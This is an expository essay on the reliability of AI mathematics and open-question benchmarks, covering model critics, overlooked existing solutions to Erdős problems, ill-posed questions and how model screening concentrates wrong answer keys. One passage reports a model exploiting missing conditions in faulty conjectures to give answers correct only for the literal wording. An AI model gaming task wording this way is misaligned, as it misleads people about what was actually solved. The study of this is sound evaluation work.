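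Marro and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that their critics miss few errors. The first is that GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's critiques, including 95% of GPT-3.5's. They conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. However, their combined measure of precision and recall has almost exactly the values one would get by leaving out every answer that the critics accepted. The agreement rates therefore appear to measure only precision. Most of the errors that the critics alleged were real, but the rates don't show how many errors the critics missed.

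Other studies suggest that models miss a fair number of invalid proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that models were worse at rejecting invalid proofs than at accepting valid ones. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a standard check by a model caught 8 of 10 invalid research-level proofs. A stricter check of every step caught all 10, but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs. Models may be even worse at noticing faulty questions, since no model in *Soohak* recognised more than half of the ill-posed problems.

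The second piece of evidence is that surviving answers rarely contradict each other. GPT-5.4 found a conflict in only 160 of 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question (4.2%), and in at most 0.4% of pairs from any two of the strong models. But this test can't detect errors that both answers share. *MathDuels* has a similar gap, because its verifier examines a problem only if at least one solver disagrees with the author's answer.

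A more direct test would use questions with known answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, in which models are asked to prove claims that recent papers have refuted. Researchers could give the critics the false proofs that models produce and count how many the critics fail to refute.

### Whether shared errors matter for rankings

One defence is that an error shared by all the models doesn't change their ranking. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) uses this argument for a benchmark whose reference answers came from models. The argument holds if every model makes the error, but the best model may not. Suppose seven models share a misconception and the eighth answers correctly. The model that wrote the question could claim that the correct answer is wrong, and the six judges could unanimously agree. The best model would then lose, and no person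 would see the dispute. The debate gives that model a chance to persuade at least one judge, but the benchmark would still be least reliable for the strongest model, which is the most important one to measure.

Unanimity among model judges is weaker protection against error than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent judges, and its unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. People often disagree about how such sentences are related, so specific claims about mathematics may be easier to settle. Still, Marro and colleagues' automated panel settled more than 90% of the claims about answers without a person, so it would be worth having people check a random sample of its verdicts.

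Marro and colleagues accept that an answer may survive today's critics and fail against later ones. They consider this an advantage because they can run stronger critics on the existing questions and update the scores, whereas a conventional benchmark needs new questions to remain useful. They also argue that no stronger guarantee is available once people can't check whole answers.

This is a good reply for errors that a later model can find, but it doesn't help much when a new model comes out and no stronger critic exists. Better critics may also share more of the errors they are supposed to catch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if both are accurate overall.

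## Does a missing answer show that a question is hard?

A question may seem unanswered because it is hard, because nobody has tried to answer it, or because the benchmark's builder missed an existing answer. Builders disagree about how much they need to know about past attempts. Nie and colleagues infer that the questions in UQ are hard because people had at least two years to answer each one, and many had read it and voted for it. Epoch AI wants the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems to have "resisted serious attempts" by mathematicians. Adamczewski used the 492 conjectures in OEIS Open without knowing whether anyone had worked on them, and thinks most have probably received little attention.

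A problem's history affects what it means for a model to solve it. If specialists tried for decades and failed, the model has done something they could not. If nobody had tried, the right specialist might have solved it quickly. If the solution was in an old paper, the model may have found it there or learned it in training.

| Why no answer is known | What would show this |
|---|---|
| People tried and failed | Accounts of failed attempts, or papers that prove part of the result |
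| Nobody seriously tried | Nothing shows it directly, but few readers, citations or partial results make it more likely |
| Somebody answered it elsewhere | The answer itself, which a literature search or a specialist might turn up |

A question is *apparently open* if it has no known answer only because people neglected it or overlooked a source that answers it. Votes, views and age can't rule this out. They show that people saw the question and cared about it, which makes serious attempts more likely, but the answer could still be in a book that none of the readers knew.

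Missing evidence is also hard to interpret. Mathematicians rarely publish their failures, so many people may have tried to solve a problem that has no recorded attempts. A literature search that finds nothing may also have missed relevant work.

### What thousands of silent readers show

A simple calculation shows how much exposure can establish. Let *p* be the share of visits that come from someone who could answer the question and would bother to do so. If visits are independent, the probability that *N* of them produce no answer is

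(1 − *p*)^*N*.

The highest minimum that UQ set for any site was 2,000 views. If one visit in 500 came from someone who could and would answer, a question with that many views would have a 1.8% chance of staying unanswered. If the figure were one in 10,000, the chance would be 82%. The lack of an answer after 2,000 views is therefore good evidence that the question is not easy for the site's usual readers, but very weak evidence that it would be hard for specialists who seldom visit. Views also include repeat visits by the same people, which weakens the evidence further. A question's age adds little evidence unless new people keep reading it.

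For example, Nie and colleagues themselves identified the comic about astronauts on Europa. Answering the question required remembering the strip or finding the right web page, but no new knowledge.

Nie and colleagues accept that somebody may have solved a UQ question elsewhere, but still consider a correct answer useful. They also note that the science fiction questions tend to test how well a model can browse, and finding an answer on an obscure website is a reasonable test of that. However, identifying a comic from a plot summary takes a different ability from proving a new theorem, and both count equally as solved questions.

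### What citations show about the OEIS conjectures

Adamczewski tried to measure how much attention his conjectures had received. The 492 conjectures concern 444 number sequences. For each sequence, he collected the links and references in its OEIS entry and searched OpenAlex, a database of academic works, for publications that mention it. He also had GPT-5.5 use the entries' revision histories to work out who had proposed each conjecture and when.

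For 47% of the conjectures, the sequence's entry lists no links or references. This suggests that few people have worked hard on these conjectures, since the entry would probably mention such work. But volunteers add the references, so some work may be missing.

The other 53% are harder to interpret. Adamczewski points out that a work citing a sequence need not discuss the conjecture about it. The sequence of prime numbers has a large literature, for example, but a conjecture about primes added tomorrow might never be read. A lack of citations to a sequence can therefore suggest that its conjecture was neglected, but citations are poor evidence that anyone attempted it.

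The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun proposed about 180 of the 492 conjectures (37%), and 126 other people proposed nearly all the rest. Other people are less likely to have worked on each of 180 conjectures than on one or two, although a prolific author's problems can attract attention, as Erdős's have. Conjectures from the same author may also be solvable by similar methods, in which case the 492 conjectures provide less information than 492 unrelated ones would.

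Some of the neglect is deliberate, because leaving out famous problems tends to remove the ones that the most people have tried. Adamczewski suggests that a future benchmark could instead have a model look for problems that have attracted considerable interest.

OEIS Open can still compare models, since all of them are tested on the same conjectures and a conjecture can be hard for models whether or not a person ever tried it. The missing record of human attempts matters when someone uses the scores to compare models with mathematicians, because nobody knows what share of the conjectures a competent number theorist would settle in a week.

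### How many "open" Erdős problems already had answers

The best evidence on overlooked answers comes from the website where Thomas Bloom has catalogued Erdős's problems since 2023. Erdős scattered his questions across more than a thousand papers, so it is hard to find out whether each one has been solved. According to Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the site's "open" label meant in practice that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and found none. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the site's 1,105 problems had this label. That month, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open.

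In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems then marked as open, as reported in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Aletheia includes a model that checks its answers, which narrowed them to 212 that might be correct. Mathematicians set aside 12 of these as ambiguous and graded the other 200. They found 137 wrong and 63 technically correct, but 50 of the correct answers addressed a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, and only 13 addressed the question he meant.

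Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia found five of these existing solutions. It worked out answers to the other three problems, and people later found the earlier solutions. The remaining five answers appeared to be new.

Some of the earlier solutions were in surprising places:

- Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.
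- An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, and its authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem.
- Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. Another group reported this case.
- Erdős himself had resolved Problem 333 in a 1977 paper. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto announced an AI solution to it as the first of its kind, and another user pointed out the old paper a few hours later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

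The study establishes only that at least 8 of the 700 Erdős problems listed as open, or just over 1%, were already solved. Nobody knows how many of the other 687 were. The proportion among the 13 problems that Aletheia answered, 8 in 13, can't be applied to the full list, because a system is more likely to answer a problem if it is easy or its solution is in print.

For a benchmark, though, the higher share matters more, because a score counts only successes. Even if very few questions in a set of 700 had overlooked answers, a model could earn most of its score on them. A small random sample checked before the test might include none of these questions, so checking every success afterwards would be much more informative, and there are far fewer successes than questions to check.

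Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest part of their work was checking whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the intended question. At one stage they believed that nine of their solutions were new, but the number fell to five as they searched further and consulted outside experts. It may since have fallen to four, the number reported by both *Quanta Magazine* and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

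Feng and colleagues' experts thought that none of the five solutions that seemed new would merit a research paper alone, and that some were at the level of an exercise for graduate students. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems were open through "obscurity rather than difficulty". This is a fair description of the 13 problems, but not of the hundreds that Aletheia failed to solve, some of which mathematicians had worked on for decades.

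Terence Tao and others kept a public record of AI's contributions to the Erdős problems until mid-2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts the problems in each of the record's categories, using data up to 30 June. In 57 cases, an AI system produced a result without significant human help and nobody had found comparable earlier work. In 24 cases, an AI system produced a result in the same way, but somebody later found comparable earlier work. If the two categories don't overlap, people have found such work for 24 of 81 results, or about 30%, and this share can rise as they keep looking. However, comparable work need not contain the same result, and the record includes partial and incorrect solutions.

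The record also lists 77 problems for which people used AI to search the literature, equal to about a tenth of the roughly 700 that the site listed as open in late 2025. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025, mostly by finding existing work. Some of the searches found only related or partial results, and the count can't include existing solutions that everyone has still missed, so 77 isn't an estimate of how many problems were already solved.

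The Erdős list may be worse than most, because it is so large and so many of its problems were obscure. But smaller collections are affected too. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems for testing AI, removed a group theory problem when a second review showed that the answer was already in the literature.

### Why published successes cannot give a success rate

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) used a model to read 32,944 mathematics papers from March to August 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed a substantive use of AI, such as help in constructing a proof. These papers yielded 717 records of named open problems. The model labelled 510 (71%) as fully resolved, 93 as partly resolved, 103 as still open and 11 as unclear. The 71% could give the impression that AI systems solve most of the open problems people give them, which would suggest that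 few of those problems are hard, but it covers only problems recorded in papers that disclosed AI use.

Mathematicians mostly write papers when they have something to report, so the 71% is not a success rate. It could be the same whether they had used AI on 1,000 open problems or on 100,000. The 103 records labelled "open" are also not a count of failures, because a paper may discuss an open problem without a serious attempt to solve it, and the same conjecture can appear in several records.

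The labels come from the papers' own descriptions of their results, and Jin and colleagues did not check whether the proofs were correct or whether anyone had solved the problems before. Their list of the 50 oldest resolved problems begins with the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Ramanujan posed in 1913 and Trygve Nagell had already proved in 1948. It also includes a theorem that Alexander Grothendieck proved in the 1950s. The two papers behind these entries probably contain Lean translations of known proofs, since both mention Aristotle, an AI system for writing formal proofs.

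Some of the problems were also new. Of the 329 records that give a date, 36 are for problems posed in 2026, the same year as the papers, so mathematicians had had only months to try them.

Feng and colleagues reported that they tried 700 problems, but dividing their 13 solutions by 700 doesn't give a meaningful success rate. As *From Solvers to Research* points out, the 13 include solutions that Aletheia only found in print, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. Counting only the five apparently new solutions gives 0.7%, but some of the 700 problems should not have been on the list. A meaningful rate requires a complete list of attempts and a check of each problem's history.

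### What it costs to require failed attempts

Epoch AI checks this history before it admits a problem. To qualify for the lowest of its four levels of importance, a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A call for contributions was slightly less strict. It required that at least two professional mathematicians had tried the problem, so two co-authors working together would be enough. Epoch AI pays the contributors, who write an account of the problem's history as part of their work.

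Failed attempts by capable teams are much better evidence of difficulty than votes or age, because they show that people who could work on the problem did. They also make an overlooked solution less likely, since a team that spends months on a problem has a strong reason to search the literature first. But this evidence relies on contributors to describe the attempts accurately, and even if two teams failed, they may not have tried very hard.

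Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to problems that ask for an improvement on a published record. Once somebody beats the record, it marks the problem as solved. It may keep testing models against the new record, but by default it doesn't count those tests as part of the benchmark, because fewer people have tried to beat a new record than an old one.

The requirement reduces the number of problems. FrontierMath: Open Problems had 50 at its full launch, compared with 492 in OEIS Open and 500 in UQ, which had thousands more in reserve. The requirement explains only part of this difference, because each of Epoch AI's problems must also have its own verifier and interest mathematicians.

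The candidates for FrontierMath Erdős all came from one list, so it is easier to see how many problems such a selection leaves out. Bloom had previously criticised the use of the full list as a benchmark, partly because people had put such different amounts of effort into its problems. For the new benchmark he chose about a tenth of the problems still open, and most of those he chose had received a great deal of attention in recent decades. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the choice was a personal judgement and that other mathematicians would have chosen differently.

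A small set of very hard problems separates models poorly, and this one could not rank the four models that scored zero. But a success is much easier to interpret. Bloom thinks many of the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems were straightforward variations on known techniques, applied to questions that mathematicians had forgotten. He regards the solution to the unit distance problem as a watershed because that problem was famous and mathematicians had already published many papers and partial results on it.

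Even when people have studied a problem for years without solving it, their failure shows only that the problem was hard for people. One of Bloom's selected problems, number 74, is about infinite networks of points and lines. Suppose that, for any *n* points of a network, removing very few of the lines between them makes it possible to colour the points with two colours so that no remaining line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of removals grew with *n*. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that three colours are always enough if that number grows slowly enough.

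GPT-6 Astra solved this problem in all six attempts, which cost $47 to $271 each, and Adamczewski and Bloom describe the argument as elementary. The problem may have stayed unsolved because mathematicians had spent their effort trying to construct a network that does not exist.

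## Can anyone tell in advance that a question has an answer?

A test for difficulty also selects questions that have no answer, because experts fail those every time. Suppose a builder collects 1,000 questions, of which 50 have no answer, and specialists can solve 90% of the other 950. If the builder keeps only the questions that specialists fail, 95 answerable questions remain alongside all 50 unanswerable ones, so the unanswerable share rises from 5% to about 34%. If the specialists could solve 98% of the 950, only 19 answerable questions would remain, and about 72% of the set would have no answer.

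UQ's model filter risks keeping questions that have no answer. Nie and colleagues reject a question if its estimated expert solvability is above 70%, but they set no lower limit, so even an estimate of 0% counts in its favor. Within the filter, only the yes/no votes can remove an impossible question.

### Four reasons a question may have no answer

Some questions rest on a false premise. "What is the last digit of the largest prime number?" has no answer because, as Euclid proved, there is no largest prime. Anyone who knows the proof will reject the question, but a false premise that nobody has examined can look sound.

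Missing information can mean that the question leaves something out, or that the evidence no longer exists. A UQ question from the History site, which asks when and where people built the first overland route from Sweden to Finland, could have both problems. Other users pointed out that "road" meant little without a definition, so the asker added one that excludes hunting tracks. The wording is now fairly clear, but the surviving records may still not be enough to date the route.

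Other questions ask for an object that does not exist. In 1901 Gaston Tarry proved that there are no two orthogonal Latin squares of order 6. HorizonMath includes a related problem about squares of order 10. A question that asked for two orthogonal squares of order 6 would be faulty because the task is impossible, but a question that asked whether they exist could be answered correctly with "no".

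Finally, the standard axioms of mathematics may neither prove nor refute a statement. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1940 that the axioms cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it.

Nie and colleagues' instructions to o4-mini cover false premises and missing information, but do not specifically mention nonexistent objects or undecidable statements. Adding these cases would probably not help much, because proving that an object does not exist can be a research problem, whereas a careful reader can sometimes spot a bad premise from the text alone. Marro and colleagues' method of admitting questions by criticism has the same limit, since a critic who fails to find an object has not shown that none exists.

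Missing conditions are common even in published conjectures. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, researchers gave OpenAI models 200 conjectures from recent papers, and the models proposed counterexamples to 70. A model reviewer judged that a significant share of these used cases the mathematicians had probably meant to exclude, such as the trivial group, which has a single element, or a network with a single point. Many conjectures depend on assumptions that appear pages earlier or that specialists take for granted. The researchers had a model extract the necessary context from each paper, but a second model often found the extracted context insufficient, even after they improved the instructions and tried stronger models.

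### How well models predict what people can solve

Nie and colleagues did not compare o4-mini's estimates of expert solvability with real experts' results. The closest large comparison uses students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models rate the difficulty of about 4,200 exam questions for which they had data from real test-takers. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The models saw the correct answers, so they only had to judge each question's difficulty.

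The average rank correlation between the models' ratings and the students' results was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best, with 0.44. UQ's judge, o4-mini, scored 0.35, and the newer GPT-5 scored 0.34. If the ratings and the true difficulties follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.35 means that the model puts two random questions in the right order about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The leading models tended to rate questions as too easy, and their ratings fell in a narrow range. They also agreed with one another more than with the students. One likely reason is that these questions are easy for models. For 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, more than 90% of models answered correctly.

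If o4-mini overrates experts in the same way, UQ's filter will discard some hard questions, but a builder with thousands of candidates can spare them. The wording of UQ's prompt may push the estimates in the opposite direction. Bunched estimates are a more serious problem for a fixed limit, because a small change in the prompt's wording could move many questions across the limit.

Better prompts may help. Li and colleagues also asked each model to imagine a weak, an average and a strong student. Averaging these ratings with the original one raised o4-mini's correlation to 0.44 and GPT-5's to 0.47. UQ's filter also averages three ratings, but all three come from the same prompt. Researchers might also use a model's internal activity instead of its written rating. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), simple statistical tools trained on the internal activity of 60 models recovered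 human difficulty ratings for mathematics and coding problems well, but were much worse at recovering ratings that models had produced.

But exam questions all have answers, so Li and colleagues' study cannot show whether a model can tell a very hard question from an impossible one. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this, although it covers a model's forecasts of its own success, not of experts' success. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which applies calculus to curved shapes. The model had to choose conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. It then spent about three weeks working on them.

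Eight of the conjectures turned out to have been solved before the model made its forecasts, and five were faulty. For the other 87, the average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model found nine. Its average squared error, the usual measure of forecast accuracy, was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

The forecasts were more useful for ranking the conjectures. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance (24%), and 5 of the other 70 (7%). The ranking was weaker in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, which used a random sample of conjectures instead of the model's own choice. A model's scores for how soon a conjecture might be solved averaged 0.34 for those with a proposed proof and 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved, and the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

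The five faulty conjectures are the most relevant to a benchmark builder. Three did not make a clear true-or-false claim. The other two lacked a condition. In one of them, a number *a* could be 0, which made an equation impose no constraint. The model exploited both gaps, giving answers that were correct for the wording but did not settle what the mathematicians had meant to ask. Khaitan and colleagues' published averages imply that the model had given the five faulty conjectures a 58% chance on average, close to the figure for the sound ones. Five is a small sample, but the forecasts did not distinguish the faulty conjectures from the sound ones.

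Estimates like these can help benchmark builders decide which questions experts should examine first. But they are poor evidence of how likely experts are to solve a question, and there is little reason to think they can distinguish hard questions from impossible ones.

### Problems that may have no solution to find

Epoch AI accepts that some of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems are impossible. By combining very rough guesses about each problem, it estimates that the share is very likely at least 10% and "probably (hopefully)" under 40%, or 5 to 20 of the original 50.

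Epoch AI's verifiers can usually confirm that an object exists, but not that none does. Even if an object exists, it may be too large for any computer to check.

Epoch AI excludes problems that mathematicians broadly agree have no solution. Its example is a request for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026), so no counterexample exists.

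Expectations about whether a problem has a solution can be wrong. Adamczewski notes that in July 2026 Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with help from Claude Fable 5. A benchmark builder who had assumed the conjecture was true would have left out the problem of finding a counterexample, even though one exists and a computer can check it. Epoch AI therefore keeps problems on which opinion is divided, especially if they are important. One of these amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which says that every smooth shape that is topologically equivalent to a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to it by the stricter standards of calculus. No model can solve this problem if the conjecture is true.

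Solved cases similar to an open question are sometimes better evidence than opinion that it has an answer. Hadamard matrices were known for every smaller multiple of four, which was a good reason to expect one with 668 rows, though not a proof.

The share of impossible problems also grows as a benchmark ages. Suppose 10 of the original 50 problems have no solution. After Epoch AI removes 20 that people and models have solved, 10 of the remaining 30 are impossible, so the share has risen from 20% to 33%. If a later model solves nothing, it may be because few solvable problems are left.

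If somebody proves that the object a problem asks for does not exist, and mathematicians accept the proof, Epoch AI will update the benchmark. It will credit AI if the proof came mainly from AI, and otherwise remove the problem. Epoch AI does not judge such proofs itself, so a model that correctly concludes that a problem is impossible gets no credit from the verifier, however good its argument.

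### Accepting a proof that the conjecture is false

Adamczewski's OEIS Open avoids most of this difficulty by accepting a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation. In an earlier version of the task, Tsoukalas and colleagues asked for a proof that the conjecture was equivalent to a truth value, which the model could set to true or false. Both versions make a false conjecture a fair problem. The same approach works when a question asks for an object that does not exist, because a model can prove that there is none.

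Three problems remain. The first is that a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms, as the continuum hypothesis is of the standard ones, so that neither it nor its negation could be proved. Many conjectures about whole numbers would have to be true if they were independent. Meissner's conjecture about the remainders of squares, for example, makes a claim about every whole number *n* that a computer can check for any particular *n*. A single exception would disprove it, so if it were independent there would be no exception, and it would be true even though no model could prove it. OEIS Open would give no credit for showing this.

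The second problem is misformalisation, and accepting negations makes one form of it worse. A formal statement that lacks a condition is often false for a trivial reason. Such a problem would be impossible to solve in a benchmark that accepted only proofs of the conjecture, but it is easy in OEIS Open, which also accepts disproofs. A model that gave the trivial group as a counterexample would earn as much credit as one that found a deep counterexample. A false premise can also go unnoticed in Lean. Its main library defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0, so a formal question about "the smallest number with this property" has an answer even when no number has the property.

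A human review gives some reassurance about OEIS Open. Tsoukalas and colleagues had people check all 44 conjectures that their system settled, and the reviewers found no misformalisations. Faulty statements tend to be easier to settle, so they should have been overrepresented among those 44. Adamczewski did not repeat the review for the larger number of conjectures that newer models settled, and thinks some of the 492 statements are probably faulty.

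Khaitan and colleagues used two models to check their Lean statements, a method other benchmark builders could copy. One model translated each statement back into literal English, and the second compared the translation with the original conjecture. In an early draft, this exposed a missing change of scale that would have made one of the assumptions meaningless. The check cannot find a condition that is also missing from the original conjecture.

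The third problem is that mathematicians value some results that neither prove nor disprove a conjecture. Adamczewski's example is a proof that a conjecture implies the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1. Such a proof would show that the new conjecture is at least as hard to prove as the Collatz conjecture. Mathematicians would often consider the matter closed for now, but OEIS Open gives no credit for the result.

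### When the best reply is that nobody knows

UQ has a real case of this kind, in the question about a chain of number systems that may or may not grow forever. The person who asked called the numbers "hyper" algebraic. The chain starts with A₀, the rational numbers. A₁ contains every real number that solves an equation made from powers of *x*, with coefficients and exponents from A₀. For example, √2 is in A₁ because it solves *x*² − 2 = 0. A₂ takes its coefficients and exponents from A₁, and so on. The number 2^(1/√2) is in A₂ because it solves

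*x*^√2 − 2 = 0,

and a theorem by Gelfond and Schneider shows that it is not in A₁. The question is whether every later step also adds new numbers.

OpenAI's o3-pro showed that each of the first two steps adds new numbers, and said that the rest was an open problem. It also said that the chain would grow forever if Schanuel's conjecture were true. The conjecture is a broad, unproved statement about the algebraic relationships between numbers and their exponentials.

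UQ's validator is instructed to reject an answer that is partial or "just states that this is an open problem", but it passed the reply. The person who asked the question thought the reply was "on the mark", although Schanuel's conjecture would settle only part of what they wanted to know. They encouraged the researchers to develop that part. Nie and colleagues recorded the verdict as "Correct (Borderline)".

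The reply could be accepted because it does more than call the problem open. Readers can infer the probable answer from its link to a well-known conjecture, whereas in Adamczewski's example the link shows how hard the question is. The objection is that nobody yet knows whether the chain stops, so a benchmark that counts the question as solved is counting an open problem as solved.

The reply also contains a mistake in its argument for the link. It claims that if Schanuel's conjecture is true, then for every irrational α, 2^(1/α) solves no equation of the required form with exponents built from α. But 2^(1/α) always solves *x*^α − 2 = 0, the equation o3-pro had used for α = √2. The link may still be right, as the person who asked believed, but this argument does not establish it. The validator's instructions also rule out answers with any errors.

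A benchmark could better handle answers that depend on an unproven conjecture by putting them in a separate category and requiring a proof that the conjecture implies the answer. For example, "If Schanuel's conjecture is true, the chain never stops" is a definite mathematical claim that experts can mark right or wrong while the original question stays open.

*The Impossible Test* (Noever and McKee, 2024) uses unanswerable questions to test whether models will answer "I don't know", a reply that UQ's validator should reject. It turns 675 problems, largely from Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems, into multiple-choice questions on which "I don't know" is always the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, choosing that answer 69% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 37% of the time, GPT-4o 23% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 3%.

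These scores are hard to interpret as a measure of whether models admit what they don't know. A model that always chose "I don't know" would score 100%, so the test needs answerable questions mixed in. Some of the other options were also plainly wrong. One question was about Legendre's conjecture that there is always a prime between two consecutive squares. Its options included the claims that 24 is prime and that all squares are even. A model could rule these out and reach the right choice without knowing that the conjecture was unproved.

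A correct answer can also become wrong. Noever and McKee point out that a question about quantum behaviour might have seemed unsolvable in the 1920s only because of when it was asked. When they published their test, "I don't know" was the right reply to a question about whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. That reply became wrong in November 2026 because of Alpöge's proof.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that models often represent internally that a problem is unsolvable without saying so. Its own experiments separate two patterns of internal activity, one for recognising that a problem is unsolvable and one for saying that it is. The final reply usually follows the second. A yes/no vote on whether a question is answerable, like the one in UQ's filter, may therefore miss some of what the model has detected.

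## What happens when questions that a strong model answers are thrown out

Benchmark builders screen questions with models because people are bad at guessing what models find hard. HLE's contributors were trying to stump the leading models, but only about 19% of their submissions passed the screen, going by Phan and colleagues' figures. Without screening, reviewers would have had about five times as many questions to read, most of them useless for measuring progress beyond the models of 2024.

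Screening can also expose mistakes, because an author has a reason to check the answer key when a model's answer differs from it. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where mathematicians wrote questions and saw five models attempt them. Many of the mathematicians then revised their questions, and some changed their own answers.

However, a model also fails a question when the answer key is wrong. If the model answers correctly, the grading program marks it wrong for not matching the key, and the question is kept as a hard one. Screening therefore removes many sound questions and hardly any faulty ones.

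### How screening concentrates faulty questions

Throwing out the questions that a strong model answers correctly raises the share with wrong answer keys, just as keeping only the questions that specialists fail raises the share that are unanswerable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 950. If the model never matches a wrong key, 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones remain, so the faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%.

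In general, let *e* be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, and *a* the share of sound questions that the model answers. The survivors are all of the faulty questions, *e*, and the sound ones that the model failed, (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*). The share of survivors with a wrong key is therefore

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

| Wrong keys among submissions | Model answers 50% of sound questions | 80% | 95% | 99% |
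|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 51% | 84% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% | 92% |

A stronger model makes the problem worse because it removes more of the sound questions but no more of the faulty ones. If the model answers a fraction *a* of the sound questions, screening multiplies the ratio of faulty to sound questions by 1/(1 − *a*). That factor is 5 for a model that answers 80% of sound questions and 100 for one that answers 99%. An error rate that hardly mattered when models were weak can therefore make a benchmark screened with a strong model unreliable.

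Models sometimes match a wrong key, by guessing or by making the same mistake as the question's writer. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, an audit of HLE by researchers at Alibaba, tested models on questions whose wording or key they had corrected. Before the corrections, the models' answers matched the key 8% to 20% of the time. Some of those keys were already correct, so the rate for wrong keys is probably lower. Even if models matched 20% of wrong keys, the share of surviving questions that are faulty in the example would fall only from 21% to 17%.

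Unclear wording has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose a question has two equally natural readings with different answers, and the key gives one of them. A model that would answer 80% of such questions correctly if they were clear picks the intended reading half the time, so it matches the key 40% of the time. The ambiguous question therefore has a 60% chance of being kept, compared with 20% for a clear one.

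The same formula applies to open questions if *e* is the share of candidates that have no answer. UQ's model filter kept 22.7% of the questions it received, so if it had kept every unanswerable one, their share would have risen more than fourfold, for example from 2% to 9%. The filter's yes/no votes tend to lower this share, but it would still rise unless the filter rejected at least 77.3% of the unanswerable questions, the proportion it rejected overall. Nie and colleagues did not measure whether it did.

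### What the audits of Humanity's Last Exam found

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in HLE while testing its own agent on the biology and chemistry questions. In July 2025 it reported that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the text-only questions in those subjects had answers that directly conflicted with published research. It combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, and released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

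The 29% figure could be too high, because an answer that conflicts with the literature may still be correct. Published papers contain mistakes, and HLE invited questions based on contributors' own experiments. The figure could also be too low, because this method can't find errors on points that nobody has published about.

Phan and colleagues then asked experts whether they agreed with the answer keys. The experts disagreed with 15.4% of the keys in the public set and with about 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The rate for that subset rose to 25% when based on a single expert's judgement, which Phan and colleagues consider close to FutureHouse's setting. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how much agreement each audit required before counting an answer as wrong.

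Zhai and colleagues' February 2026 audit covers all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists first judged each question, its answer and the author's explanation separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times apiece. A second group of experts then used the specialists' judgments and the models' attempts to decide whether the question was sound. If a question was faulty but repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections that kept its original purpose, and the experts chose between these corrections or combined them.

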